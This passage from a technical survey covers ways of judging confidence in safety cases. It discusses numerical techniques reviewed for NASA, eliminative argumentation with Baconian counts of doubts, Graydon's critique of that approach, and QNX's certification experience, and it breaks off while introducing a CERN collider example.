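Weaver had already rejected Bayesian networks for safety arguments. According to Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Weaver objected that they require a conditional probability for every link between premises and conclusions, that these probabilities are subjective, and that the probability tables hide the structure of the argument. He instead proposed a scale of confidence levels, with tables for combining them. For example, two premises of different kinds at level 3 could support a conclusion at level 4. He gave no evidence that these combination tables were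 sound. Graydon compared five ways of describing confidence, including integrity levels, Bayesian networks and Weaver's scale, and found none that suited every use.

### The NASA review

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined the numerical schemes more closely for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They collected every proposal they could find and identified twelve techniques in fifteen papers. Five techniques used Bayesian belief networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which keep belief in a claim separate from uncertainty about it. This lets an assessor with no evidence record that she does not know, instead of having to choose a probability such as 50%.

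Most of the papers demonstrated their technique on a single example in which the answer looked reasonable. Only two techniques came with any empirical evidence. For one, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the technique's results differed from a student's own by about one step on a five-point scale. When students repeated an assessment, their own answers differed by almost as much. But the researchers used the same answers to tune and test the technique. For the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but they were giving their expectations and had no data on whether it worked.

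Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each published example, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, so that critics could not easily say they had misapplied the technique. They found such a case for nine of the twelve papers. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

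One of the nine was a technique that Ayoub and colleagues published in 2013. It gives each piece of evidence three scores that add up to one, for how sufficient the evidence is, how insufficient it is and how uncertain the assessor is. In Graydon and Holloway's version of the example, a system has 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the designers have eliminated 20 of them, and each proof scores 0.8 for sufficiency. A fault analysis and some tests cover the last hazard, with a combined score of 0.815. The top claim gets the average of the 21 scores, 0.801.

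If an engineer entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, the proof would not show what it was meant to, and the hazard's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.05. The average would fall only to (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21, which is 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues had not set an exact pass mark, but they had rejected a case whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. The uncertainty here is just 0.096, so the case would pass with no good evidence that anyone had dealt with hazard 20. In another version, the top claim still scores 0.777 even though operating records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than the safety limit allows.

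Averaging makes each hazard count for less as the list grows, although a single uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve techniques could hide missing or contrary evidence. Three gave very different answers when the analyst divided the hazards up differently. If the analyst relabels hazards 1 to 19 as one large hazard, the worthless proof makes up a third of the average instead of a twenty-first. Graydon and Holloway print a score of 0.079 for this version, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of three. The correct figure is about 0.56, which is still well below the 0.765 before relabelling but does not support their statement that the technique would now reject the case.

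Multiplying has the opposite fault. For one type of argument, Cyra and Górski's technique multiplies the beliefs about separate hazards. In an example with twenty hazards, an assessor has high confidence that the designers have controlled three of them and very high confidence or certainty about the rest, yet the technique gives very low confidence that the system is safe. The same effect produced the 0.36 in the toy example. It makes a well-supported case look much like one with almost no evidence about one of its hazards.

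Another counterexample concerns the small case described earlier, which argues that a system is safe because hazards A and B are gone, though there may be other hazards. Zhao and colleagues had modelled this argument as a Bayesian network. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave about 89% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway changed only the completeness figure. Confidence in safety was 90% when they set that figure to 99.9%, and 86% when they set it to 0.1%. On this model, an assessor who was almost certain that the analysts had missed hazards would still be fairly confident that the system was safe.

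A questionnaire-based technique had the simpler weakness that it could give top marks to work by two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. Its questions covered whether a second person had checked the list of hazards and whether records documented the staff's training and competence.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that the papers offered no strong evidence that ordinary safety analysts would get trustworthy results from these techniques, though they did not claim that the mathematics was wrong. Without such evidence, they saw "no plausible justification" for relying on the techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They added that nobody had a trustworthy source for the input figures, and that few of the papers explained how high a score had to be. One technique needed nine probabilities and twelve network nodes for every step of reasoning, and a full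 safety case can have thousands of steps.

Graydon and Holloway thought that a technique's proposers had to show, by experiment or from historical records, that it beats the alternatives on average. They accepted that an imperfect technique might do so, and defenders could reply that nine awkward examples do not show that the techniques usually fail. Graydon and Holloway rejected the argument that assessors need some method and may as well use one of these. A number that is no more reliable than an expert's opinion can do more harm, because people tend to trust it more.

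They suggested three tests. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The accident test would be the most convincing but is the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

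### Numerical methods after 2016

Research on numerical confidence continued, and some of it used the numbers for a different purpose. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) adds probabilities to a GSN diagram for each piece of evidence and for how strongly it supports the claim above it. In one example, two independent pieces of evidence support the claim that an algorithm is correct. The assessor is 90% confident in some test results but rates their support for the claim at only 17%, because no amount of testing could cover every case. She is 50% confident in a formal proof that nobody has checked, which would fully establish the claim if it were correct.

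If nothing else supports the claim, their formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5), or about 58%. Perfect test results would raise this by less than one percentage point. Checking the proof and becoming 90% confident in it would raise the figure to about 92%. The engineers should therefore spend their time on the proof, and this would hold even if the original figures were somewhat wrong.

Hobbs and colleagues treat experts' figures as starting points to vary, and look at how much confidence in the top claim changes rather than at its absolute value. This is their answer to two common criticisms, that experts cannot supply accurate figures and that software turns rough guesses into absurdly precise results. They also record who approved each piece of evidence and which equipment produced it, because a tree diagram does not show when distant branches depend on the same person or instrument.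 In a sample safety case for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, their program detected that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report within three hours, and that she had approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

The two decimal places are an example of the precision they warn against, but the warning is useful whether the true figure is 50% or 80%, because either would be a reason for a manager to have someone else check the reports. This use of numbers avoids much of Graydon and Holloway's criticism, which concerned decisions to put a system into service, but a badly chosen rule for combining figures could still direct attention to the wrong place.

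Other researchers have replaced precise probabilities with coarser scales. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) lets assessors state their belief in phrases such as "very high belief". His method, Certus, represents these phrases mathematically and carries them up through the argument. Certus can also take account of new data from a system in use and of recorded reasons for doubt, which he thinks earlier numerical methods handle poorly. Diemert evaluated Certus in a case study and analysed properties such as its stability and sensitivity to changes. These checks are useful, but they don't show that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use only three values in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*.

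Long chains of claims remain a problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which the claims are independent and all must hold. It concludes that assessors would find it very hard to be confident enough in each claim, and harder still across a whole case. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but Littlewood and Wright's result means that an assessor would first have to check whether those arguments share a weakness.

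## 2012 to 2016: confidence as the removal of reasons for doubt

Goodenough and colleagues proposed counting doubts about a claim, while other researchers were trying to calculate the probability that it was true. An engineer who follows their method lists the reasons why the claim might be wrong, uses evidence to remove as many as she can, and reports how many she has removed and how many remain. They presented the idea in the 2012 report and the 2013 conference paper described earlier, and named the full method eliminative argumentation in a longer report in 2015.

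### Why they proposed it

Goodenough and colleagues turned to eliminative reasoning because nobody had an adequate account of confidence. In their 2012 report, they complained of an "I'll know it when I see it" quality in attempts to measure confidence. They argued that without a clear definition, nobody could decide sensibly where to spend a limited assurance budget. Later authors give a different reason for using the method, recommending it as a remedy for the kind of failure that led to the Nimrod loss.

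In the abstract of the 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues gave the same reason, that there was "no agreed approach" for explaining how confident a reader should be in the conclusions of a case. They did not argue from the Nimrod or from confirmation bias in either text. The 2015 report's subtitle, *A Basis for Arguing Confidence in System Properties*, suggests the same aim. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, a set of slides on the method, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and doesn't discuss the psychology of the people who write safety cases. BlackBerry QNX, which used the technique for a certification in 2018, gives confirmation bias as a reason in its account.

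The two reasons need different evidence. A theory of what justifies confidence could be correct even if engineers who used it found no more faults than before. The hope that they will find more is a prediction about how people behave, so only a study of engineers can test it.

### Three kinds of defeater

To find reasons for doubt, Goodenough and colleagues turned to research on defeasible arguments, which new information can overturn. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had pointed out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that everyday arguments depend on rules with exceptions. Goodenough and colleagues write such an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions.

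The philosopher John Pollock called the exceptions defeaters. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which attack a conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference to it. Henry Prakken, a researcher on formal argument, drew attention to undermining defeaters, which attack the premises. Goodenough and colleagues explain all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The inference relies on the rule that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen.

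- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. If Harry has renounced his British citizenship, he is not a British citizen, wherever he was born.
- An undermining defeater contradicts the evidence. If Harry was born in London, the premise about Bermuda is false.
- An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the evidence can be true and the claim still false. If Harry's parents were both American citizens who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British.

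Only the renunciation shows that the claim is false. A Harry born in London could easily be British, and a Harry with American parents could have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to apply for citizenship. In both cases the claim may be true, but the argument from his birth in Bermuda is no longer a good reason to believe it.

Goodenough and colleagues treat the three kinds alike when they measure confidence, because each gives a reader reason to doubt the claim. The classification helps an engineer look for such reasons in a safety case. She can ask what would contradict each claim, how each piece of evidence could be wrong, and when each inference would fail.

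Goodenough and his co-authors left out much of the theory they borrowed from. Philosophers and lawyers often use that theory to choose between rival conclusions, such as which of several suspects robbed a bank. Someone writing a safety case starts with one claim and wants to know whether it has enough support, so the researchers saw no need to model the exchange of arguments and counter-arguments.

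### Eight doubts about a small program

If an engineer has identified *n* reasons to doubt a claim and removed *i* of them, Goodenough and colleagues give the claim a Baconian probability of *i* out of *n*. They wrote this as *i*/*n* in 2012 and *i*|*n* in 2013, but it isn't a fraction in either form. With 2 out of 4, two doubts remain. Reducing this to 1 out of 2 would wrongly suggest that the engineer had identified only two doubts and that one remained.

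The ends of the scale also differ from those of ordinary probability. A Baconian probability of 0 out of 4 means that nobody has yet removed any of the four doubts. The claim may well be true, whereas an ordinary probability of zero would mean that it could not be.

Their main example is the four-block program mentioned earlier. Each run starts in block 1, goes through either block 2 or block 3, and ends in block 4. They define an "egregious" error as one that makes every run of its block fail, so one successful run through a block shows that it has none. The engineers run one test, which goes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. Goodenough and his co-authors identify eight reasons to doubt the claim that no block contains an egregious error.

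| Reason for doubt | Kind of defeater | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 contains an egregious error | Rebutting | Yes |
| Block 2 contains an egregious error | Rebutting | Yes |
| Block 3 contains an egregious error | Rebutting | No |
| Block 4 contains an egregious error | Rebutting | Yes |
| The method for judging whether the test succeeded is unreliable | Undermining | No |
| The test results belong to another version of the program | Undermining | No |
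| The record of which blocks ran is wrong | Undermining | No |
| The rule that links the tests to the claim has exceptions | Undercutting | Yes |

The rule in the last row is that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This follows from the definition of an egregious error, so the rule has no exceptions and the one undercutting doubt is removed. The test removes three of the four rebutting doubts. Nobody has yet dealt with the three doubts about the test itself, so 4 out of 8 doubts have been removed in total.

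The count applies only to the blocks that the engineers have identified. To conclude that the whole program is free of egregious errors, they must also rule out the possibility that they missed a block, which is another undercutting doubt. If this doubt is unresolved, the claim about the whole program scores 4 out of 9. Goodenough and colleagues observe that every step from lower claims to a higher one brings at least one doubt of this kind. The small case about hazards A and B had the same gap in its top step.

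They score a higher claim by pooling the doubts about the claims below it, counting any shared doubt once, and adding the doubts about the inference from those claims to the higher one. Suppose an engineer has removed 3 of 4 doubts about hazard A and 2 of 3 about hazard B, but not the doubt that there may be other hazards. If the two hazards share no doubts, the claim that the system is safe scores 5 out of 8. If all three doubts about hazard B are also doubts about hazard A, it scores 3 out of 5.

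Pooling works less well when one doubt depends on another. Goodenough and colleagues state that the eight doubts in the program example include no duplicates or dependencies. But if the engineers were wrong to think that the test succeeded, the test did not remove the doubts about blocks 1, 2 and 4. A score of 4 out of 8 counts those three doubts as removed, even though the engineers have not yet shown that the test was sound.

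### The comparison with probability

Goodenough and colleagues used the same program to explain why they preferred counting doubts to calculating a probability. The test raises the probability that the program is free of egregious errors only from 0.996 to 0.999, but it raises the count of rebutting doubts removed from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4, and the list shows that block 3 is still untested. They thought the count and the list better explained why someone should be more confident after the test.

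The contrast comes partly from how they present the probabilities. The chance that the program contains an egregious error falls from about 0.004 to 0.001, a drop of three-quarters, which is also the proportion of rebutting doubts removed. Someone who reported the chance of an error would also see that the test had made a large difference. A careful probability calculation would also show that the remaining risk is all in block 3, although the final figure alone would not.

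The count has the advantage of needing no starting probability, which makes it easier to agree on. In the example, the one in a thousand chance of an error in each block is an assumption, and Graydon and Holloway later found that nobody had a trustworthy source for such inputs. If the true chance were one in ten, the probability of an error-free program would start at about 0.66 and rise to 0.9, but the count would still go from 0 to 3 out of 4. The count therefore cannot distinguish a program that is very likely to contain an error from one that is very unlikely to.

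Goodenough and colleagues accepted that anyone deciding whether to use a system would like to know how likely it is to be safe. They suggested putting the probability in the claim. An engineer could claim that a system is safe with 99.99% probability, then list and remove reasons to doubt that claim. If the engineer plans to support a reliability claim with 15,000 tests, one reason for doubt is that more than one test will fail, and 15,000 successes in a row would remove it.

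On their account, another 15,000 successes would add no confidence because the doubt is already gone, even though 30,000 successful tests are better evidence of reliability than 15,000. An engineer who wanted credit for the additional tests would have to rewrite the claim to make it stricter, for example by specifying a lower failure rate.

### Confidence maps and the keypad

In 2013 Goodenough and colleagues introduced the confidence map, a diagram that records the doubts about an argument and how the author has dealt with each one. Unlike a typical GSN diagram, the map includes inference rules in green rectangles and defeaters in red octagons. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "But", so a reader can follow a branch almost as a series of sentences.

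They drew a map for the medical keypad described earlier. Its top claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad, and the three listed sources of error become three rebutting defeaters. The rule joining them to the claim is that if the designers have dealt with all identified design errors, they have dealt with the errors that the keypad causes. The map also includes the undercutting doubt that someone may have missed a relevant design error, which nothing in the original diagram prompted a reviewer to raise.

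Next they developed the part of the map that concerns the keypad's markings. The claim is that the markings are unambiguous. Two things would contradict it: an expert review could find an ambiguity, or a trial could produce user errors that an ambiguity explains. The evidence against these is the design review that found no ambiguities and the logs that contain no user errors. Each piece of evidence leads to further doubts, and the map has six at its lowest level:

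- The reviewers may have looked at a design that is no longer current.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to bring out every ambiguity.
- The people who took part may have been unlike typical users.
- They may have used the keypad under untypical conditions.

In the example, the author has removed the first four of the six reasons for doubt, so the claim scores 4 out of 6. The remaining two are that the users were untypical and that the conditions were untypical. Goodenough and colleagues call these residual doubts and considered them more important than the total. A manager needs to know which doubts remain, not just the score, to decide whether to pay for another trial, perhaps with nurses on a night shift, or to accept the uncertainty.

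The map contains eight defeaters, but they count only the six at the lowest level, because those replace the more general doubts above them. If the reviewed design is current and the process was sound, there is no remaining concern that a review would find an ambiguity. This rule avoids the double credit in the program example. Doubts about the test would replace the doubts about blocks 1, 2 and 4 that it was meant to remove, and the same evidence would score 1 out of 5 instead of 4 out of 8.

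When the author judges that no further doubt is credible, she stops and marks the place with a shaded circle. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes two such marks in the 2015 report. "OK" is for an inference rule that holds by logic alone, as in the four-block program, and "assumed OK" is for a place where raising another doubt seems unproductive. The author still decides when to stop, but a reviewer can see where she did so and challenge either mark.

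### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough and colleagues wrote that confirmatory evidence, such as a successful test, "is, by itself, meaningless" until a reader knows which doubt it removes. In the four-block program, a second run through blocks 1, 2 and 4 removes no doubt about the blocks, because the first run already showed that they contain no egregious errors. A successful run through block 3 would remove a doubt about that block, but someone who only counted successes would give both runs equal credit.

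The example is unusually clear because an egregious error appears every time the block containing it runs. Many real errors appear only with certain inputs, so running the same blocks again with different inputs might be useful. The method would require the engineer to state which doubt the new run was meant to remove, such as whether block 2 fails when it receives a negative number. This requirement would expose tests that engineers had run mainly because they were easy.

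"Meaningless" is still a strong word. A test can catch an error nobody had thought of, so a pass makes that error less likely. An engineer who had not listed the error would learn something from the pass but would have no doubt to cross off. Under the 2012 report's definition, her confidence would not rise until someone wrote the doubt down.

This approach makes phrases such as "weak evidence" more exact. In his slides, Goodenough uses the example of static analysis, in which a tool inspects a program's code without running it. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is that the analysis found no coding errors. An engineer might call this evidence weak because the analysis could have missed errors it should have found. The tool may not detect some of them, someone may have used it incorrectly, a reviewer may have dismissed a warning about a real error, or part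 of the code may have gone unanalysed.

She might also call it weak because, even if the analysis was perfect, the system could have other faults, such as bad timing, a confusing user interface or a mistaken specification. Analysing the code again with a better tool would help find missed coding errors, but not a mistaken specification. *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a talk from the Software Engineering Institute, also applied the three kinds of doubt to mathematical proofs. A flawless proof can still be about a model that differs from the real system.

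When an engineer finds evidence against her claim, such as a system occasionally failing in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues say she can either repair the system or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing and tell users about the limit. If she narrows the claim, the argument is sound again, but people may still use the system below freezing.

By 2015 Goodenough had added further options. The engineer may be able to show that the reported failure was not a failure. She can also reinstate a doubt she had eliminated, or accept the failure and have less confidence. He described reinstating a doubt as reducing the probability that she had eliminated it, so he evidently no longer treated every doubt as either present or gone.

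### Limits that they admitted

Goodenough and colleagues note that Harry is more likely to have had foreign parents than to have renounced his citizenship, yet the two doubts count equally. In 2012 they wrote that the number should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, and promised to deal with this in a future report.

By 2013 they had become less concerned. Graydon quotes a companion paper in which the same three researchers imagine two doubts, one more important than the other. Removing the important one should give more confidence than removing the minor one, but the score is 1 out of 2 either way. They nevertheless concluded that weighting the doubts was "not essential". They argued that a developer would not fill a safety case with very unlikely hazards to take credit for dealing with them, and would likewise leave out trivial doubts.

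Scores from different arguments are not comparable either. Goodenough and colleagues show this by dividing the argument about the four-block program by path instead of by block. The program has two paths, one through block 2 and the other through block 3. The single test follows one path and removes one of two rebutting doubts, so the score is 1 out of 2 instead of 3 out of 4. Neither argument is better, and in both the remaining doubt concerns block 3. A regulator therefore could not set a pass mark of, say, nine doubts removed out of ten, because an author could reach it by dividing the doubts differently.

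The list of doubts is never complete, as Goodenough and colleagues accepted, so a less thorough author can get a better score. Suppose the keypad map's author had thought only of the design review and never of a trial with users. She would have listed two doubts and removed both, for a score of 2 out of 2. Goodenough and colleagues call a full score "total (Baconian) confidence". An author who also considered user errors, and collected logs to rule them out, gets 4 out of 6 and has two doubts left to explain.

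In 2013 Goodenough and colleagues were still investigating why a second line of support, such as logs in addition to a review, seems to add confidence. In their method of counting doubts, a second line also brings new ones, and the score does not show whether the first line would have been enough on its own.

Goodenough and colleagues had little experience of using the method on real systems. At the end of their 2012 report, they wrote that the method needed testing on practical examples, to see how easily engineers could identify and remove doubts and whether it would work on a large case. They claimed only that it gave a good basis for understanding why some evidence increases confidence.

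### Graydon's objection

Patrick Graydon, who reviewed numerical confidence techniques with Holloway for NASA, published a separate study of Baconian probability in the same year. Goodenough and colleagues attribute to Cohen the idea of dividing doubts into those removed and those remaining. Graydon's main objection was that Cohen did not use "Baconian probability" to mean a count of doubts. He found in Cohen's books that the figures are ranks, and that Cohen had considered a measure based on counting and rejected it.

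Cohen's own example was the zoologist von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. He then varied its shape, smell and other features, in case the bees were using one of those to find it. In Cohen's scheme, researchers in a field agree on a list of such variables, ordered by how likely each is to prove a hypothesis false. Each test varies everything the previous test varied, plus one more variable.

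Suppose bee researchers order the variables they will test, with smell first, shape second and position third. The first test varies smell, the second varies smell and shape, and the third varies all three. A hypothesis that passes the second test but not the third has a rank of 2 out of 3. It has passed every test that a hypothesis of rank 1 has passed, plus one more, so it has better support. Repeating the second test a hundred times could expose a mistake in the earlier result, but could not raise the rank to 3.

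Ranks show which hypothesis has more support but not how much more, just as finishing positions in a race do not show the gaps between runners. Adding ranks therefore makes no sense. Ranks from different fields are not comparable either, except at the two ends of the scale. Cohen rejected counting partly because one variable can matter more than several others. He suggested that whether a bird is mating is perhaps more relevant to hypotheses about its plumage than the temperature is.

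Graydon found that the Software Engineering Institute's description of Cohen's idea omits three of its conditions: that the tests are specific to one class of hypotheses, that they come in order of relevance, and that each test includes the ones before it. The misunderstanding may have come from David Schum's summary of Cohen's work, which Goodenough and his co-authors used. Schum applied the idea to witnesses in court. A witness may not believe what she says, her belief may not match what she saw or heard, and her senses may have misled her. Schum asked a series of questions about each possibility and counted the ones that remained unanswered.

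Although that seems to permit adding Baconian probabilities, Schum also wrote repeatedly that algebra cannot meaningfully combine them. Graydon suggests, as a plausible reading, that Schum used the totals only to illustrate why a higher rank deserves more confidence, since it leaves fewer questions open.

Graydon objected because Cohen's conditions make it safe to compare two ranks, and a plain count has nothing to replace them. Using a term differently from its inventor is not a serious fault in itself. His example is a claim about software that depends on a test report. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Memory errors are so unlikely to have made an unnoticed difference that some readers might find the second doubt absurd, but a plain count gives both doubts equal weight.

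Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein had answered part of this objection by writing that developers would leave out trivial doubts. Graydon replied that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, and he used the three researchers' comparison of blocks and paths as proof. He allowed that most doubts in real safety cases might be similar enough in importance for the differences not to matter, but he wrote that this would need substantial evidence, and nobody had published any.

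An example he reproduces from the 2015 report shows how large the differences can be. Engineers can claim with 99% certainty that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses if it passes 4,603 random tests without a failure, because a system that failed once in a thousand uses would pass that many in a row only about 1% of the time. The map divides the tests into a group of 4,100 and a group of 503, with a separate doubt about each. Completing either group alone would remove one of the two doubts, but the engineers could then make the claim with about 98% certainty if they had completed the 4,100 tests and about 40% if they had completed the 503.

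Other researchers had begun to do more elaborate arithmetic with the counts. Graydon describes a 2016 proposal by Duan and colleagues, who convert a count into a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They set α to the number of doubts removed and β to the number remaining. They measure uncertainty by the distance between the two points where the curve's bend reverses, which is 2/(α + β − 2) × √((α − 1)(β − 1)/(α + β − 3)).

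For the keypad's 4 out of 6, α is 4, β is 2 and the uncertainty is 0.5. If the author splits each of the six doubts into two, the score becomes 8 out of 12 and the uncertainty falls to about 0.31, although she has learned nothing new. Duan and colleagues intended a longer list to give more confidence, since it can mean that someone has searched harder, but their formula gives the same result whether the extra doubts come from a harder search or from splitting existing ones.

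Returning to Cohen's ranks would not give assessors what they want either. Safety engineers often have no evidence about which of two doubts matters more, and Graydon accepted that making analysts assess doubts in a fixed order would be a substantial burden. A nominal order would be enough to make the ranks valid. But even then, an assessor could compare only inferences of the same type, such as two claims that depend on software tests, and could not grade a whole safety case or compare it with a pass mark.

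These criticisms apply to the number, not to the list of doubts. Graydon thought the 2011 proposal by Hawkins and colleagues, which does not count doubts, was consistent with the original idea of Baconian induction. He co-wrote that proposal, so he was partly judging his own work. But Goodenough and his co-authors also gave the number a minor role. In a passage that Graydon quotes from the 2015 report, they advise engineers to concentrate on the remaining doubts, because those represent the work still to do.

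Graydon thought the count might still prove useful. Its supporters would have to identify a benefit, show that using the count produces it, and show that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score. He knew of no published study that had done the last two. Until someone did, he recommended giving the count a different name from Cohen's and telling readers that nobody had shown it to be valid.

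## 2016 to 2024: what happened when engineers argued from doubts

Chris Hobbs, an engineer who worked on the safety of BlackBerry QNX's operating system, wanted to know whether the notation of a safety case affects the argument engineers make in it. He described an experiment on this at a 2016 symposium, in the same paper that called confirmation bias perhaps impossible to avoid. The paper's abstract states the question but not the design, participants or result. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) cited the experiment only as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. This does not imply that another notation would do better.

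In his 2019 paper, he explains that GSN worried him because an analyst who uses it sets out to argue that the system is safe, and the notation offered few ways to record a doubt. For example, a company might claim that its programmers are competent and cite their training records. The records may be accurate, but the teacher may have been giving the course for the first time, and it may have concentrated on C when the programmers needed C++. An analyst could colour the claim yellow to signal contrary evidence, but GSN provided no way to work out how that evidence affected the rest of the argument.

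### The BlackBerry QNX certification

From 2010 to 2016 QNX dealt with this problem by writing each case twice. It wrote one version in GSN for outside auditors, who expected that format. It wrote the other as a Bayesian belief network for its own safety engineers, because the network let them express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others.

For its 2018 certification of the same product, QNX wrote only one case. The company kept GSN but added eliminative induction, and encouraged the engineer preparing the case to record every doubt she had about the system's safety and try to eliminate it. Hobbs describes this as using confirmation bias "positively". An engineer told to argue that the system is unsafe should look for signs of danger as keenly as she would otherwise look for signs of safety.

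The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some procedural and some technical. Hobbs put the number at about 25 in a podcast interview, Embedded's *421*. The company fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others needed process changes that would take time, and for these it submitted thirteen concession requests to TÜV Rheinland, the certification body. In a concession request, a company admits that it is not fully following part of a standard and sets out a plan to correct this.

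One problem concerned static analysis. A QNX programmer who submits a code change for review must publish the results of a static analysis and justify any new warning. While preparing the earlier cases, the authors had always asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews found the same.

In 2018 the researchers instead asked whether anyone could recall a time when programmers had not followed the rule, and some programmers could. They always published results when they first submitted a change, but if a reviewer asked for revisions, they did not always publish new results for the revised code.

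This had bothered the programmers for some time. Hobbs writes that they would have reported a serious safety issue, but this one seemed too small, and they had never had an opportunity to mention it. Their earlier answer was honest, because they generally followed the rule. People who are asked whether they follow a process tend to describe what usually happens, whereas a single exception is enough to answer the new question.

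QNX also periodically sends its customers a document about bugs that could affect safety. The engineers wrote down three doubts about it: that it was incomplete, inaccurate or late. They could not eliminate the third, and when they investigated, they found that the company had not always kept to its schedule. QNX then added a punctuality metric to its quarterly quality review.

Another example concerned fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors into the core of the operating system to see how it responds. The engineers could not rule out that these errors differed from the random errors that occur in use. Once they had written this doubt down, they had to compare the tests with the conditions the tests were supposed to represent, and the company took steps to make the tests more realistic.

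### How much the QNX result shows

The QNX account lists specific faults in a product that had already passed six certifications. But it is one company's report, by an engineer who favoured the new method, and it has no control group. The 2018 team was examining the product for the seventh time, and some of the faults may have arisen since 2016. The engineers may also have searched harder because the technique was new to them.

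Hobbs does not say how many problems the earlier cases had found or how many doubts engineers raised in 2018, only that they raised many and eliminated most. A reader therefore cannot tell how much time they spent on doubts that revealed no problem, although Hobbs reports that writing one case instead of two saved a significant amount of work. He also claims that the product became safer. The repairs make this plausible, but he has no accident or failure data to support it.

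He concedes that audits could have found every problem he describes without eliminative induction, but adds that they had not. The audits had several chances to find them, so the new method evidently did something the audits did not. A company may not need the whole method to get the same benefit, since an auditor could simply have asked the programmers for exceptions.

QNX changed the diagram and the question at the same time, so it is hard to say which change led its engineers to find the problems. They had used Bayesian networks in six earlier cases without finding them, even though the networks could express doubt. This may be because a network records how sure an assessor is but has no particular place for the reasons she might be wrong. An assessor could enter 90% for "programmers follow the review process" without ever asking anyone about the other 10%.

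The static-analysis example suggests that the question mattered more, because anyone can ask it without a diagram. Hawkins starts from a similar position in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, arguing that a substantive improvement to safety cases doesn't require the new notations or better software that many papers propose.

Peter Ladkin, who had questioned the charge of confirmation bias in 2014, gave another reason to think that the engineers' reasoning was not the main problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he wrote that in decades of teaching logic he had not really seen the bias affect how people assess arguments once they had learned what he taught. The QNX result is compatible with his experience, because the engineers who wrote the earlier cases may have reasoned well from what the programmers told them and lacked only what the programmers had not volunteered.

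The notation may have contributed more to the fault injection example, because an engineer who must write doubts beside each piece of evidence has a reason to think about tests that nobody has questioned before. To separate the effect of the notation from the effect of instructions to look for ways in which the system might be unsafe, a researcher could give the same system to four groups of engineers. Two groups would use ordinary GSN and two would use a diagram with doubts, and one group of each pair would receive the instructions. QNX was trying to certify a product and had no such groups.

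In the interview, Hobbs also advises engineers using any notation to write the argument before they look for evidence, and to ask everyone with a stake in the system whether the argument would convince them if the evidence existed. This makes it harder to choose an argument to suit the available evidence. He says QNX also took its findings to the group responsible for GSN, which has since added doubt to the standard.

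### CERN and other applications

Much of the other published experience comes from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that prepares safety cases and makes Socrates, a program for drawing them. Two of its engineers, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, described their use of the method in a 2020 conference paper, *Eliminative argumentation for arguing system safety - A practitioner's experience*. Millet, Diemert and colleagues cite it in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* when they write that residual doubts help them explain risks to managers, regulators and customers. Viger, Joyce and colleagues write in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* that earlier industrial projects had shown the method to be easy to learn. Both qualities are useful, but they don't show that the method helps engineers find more faults.

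Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so Critical Systems Labs and university researchers wrote one they could publish, for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built the collider to study particle collisions. It sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. Each beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam could badly damage the machine. A protection system monitors the collider and, when it detects a problem, diverts the beams into a large graphite block. It is designed to do this within 400 microseconds.

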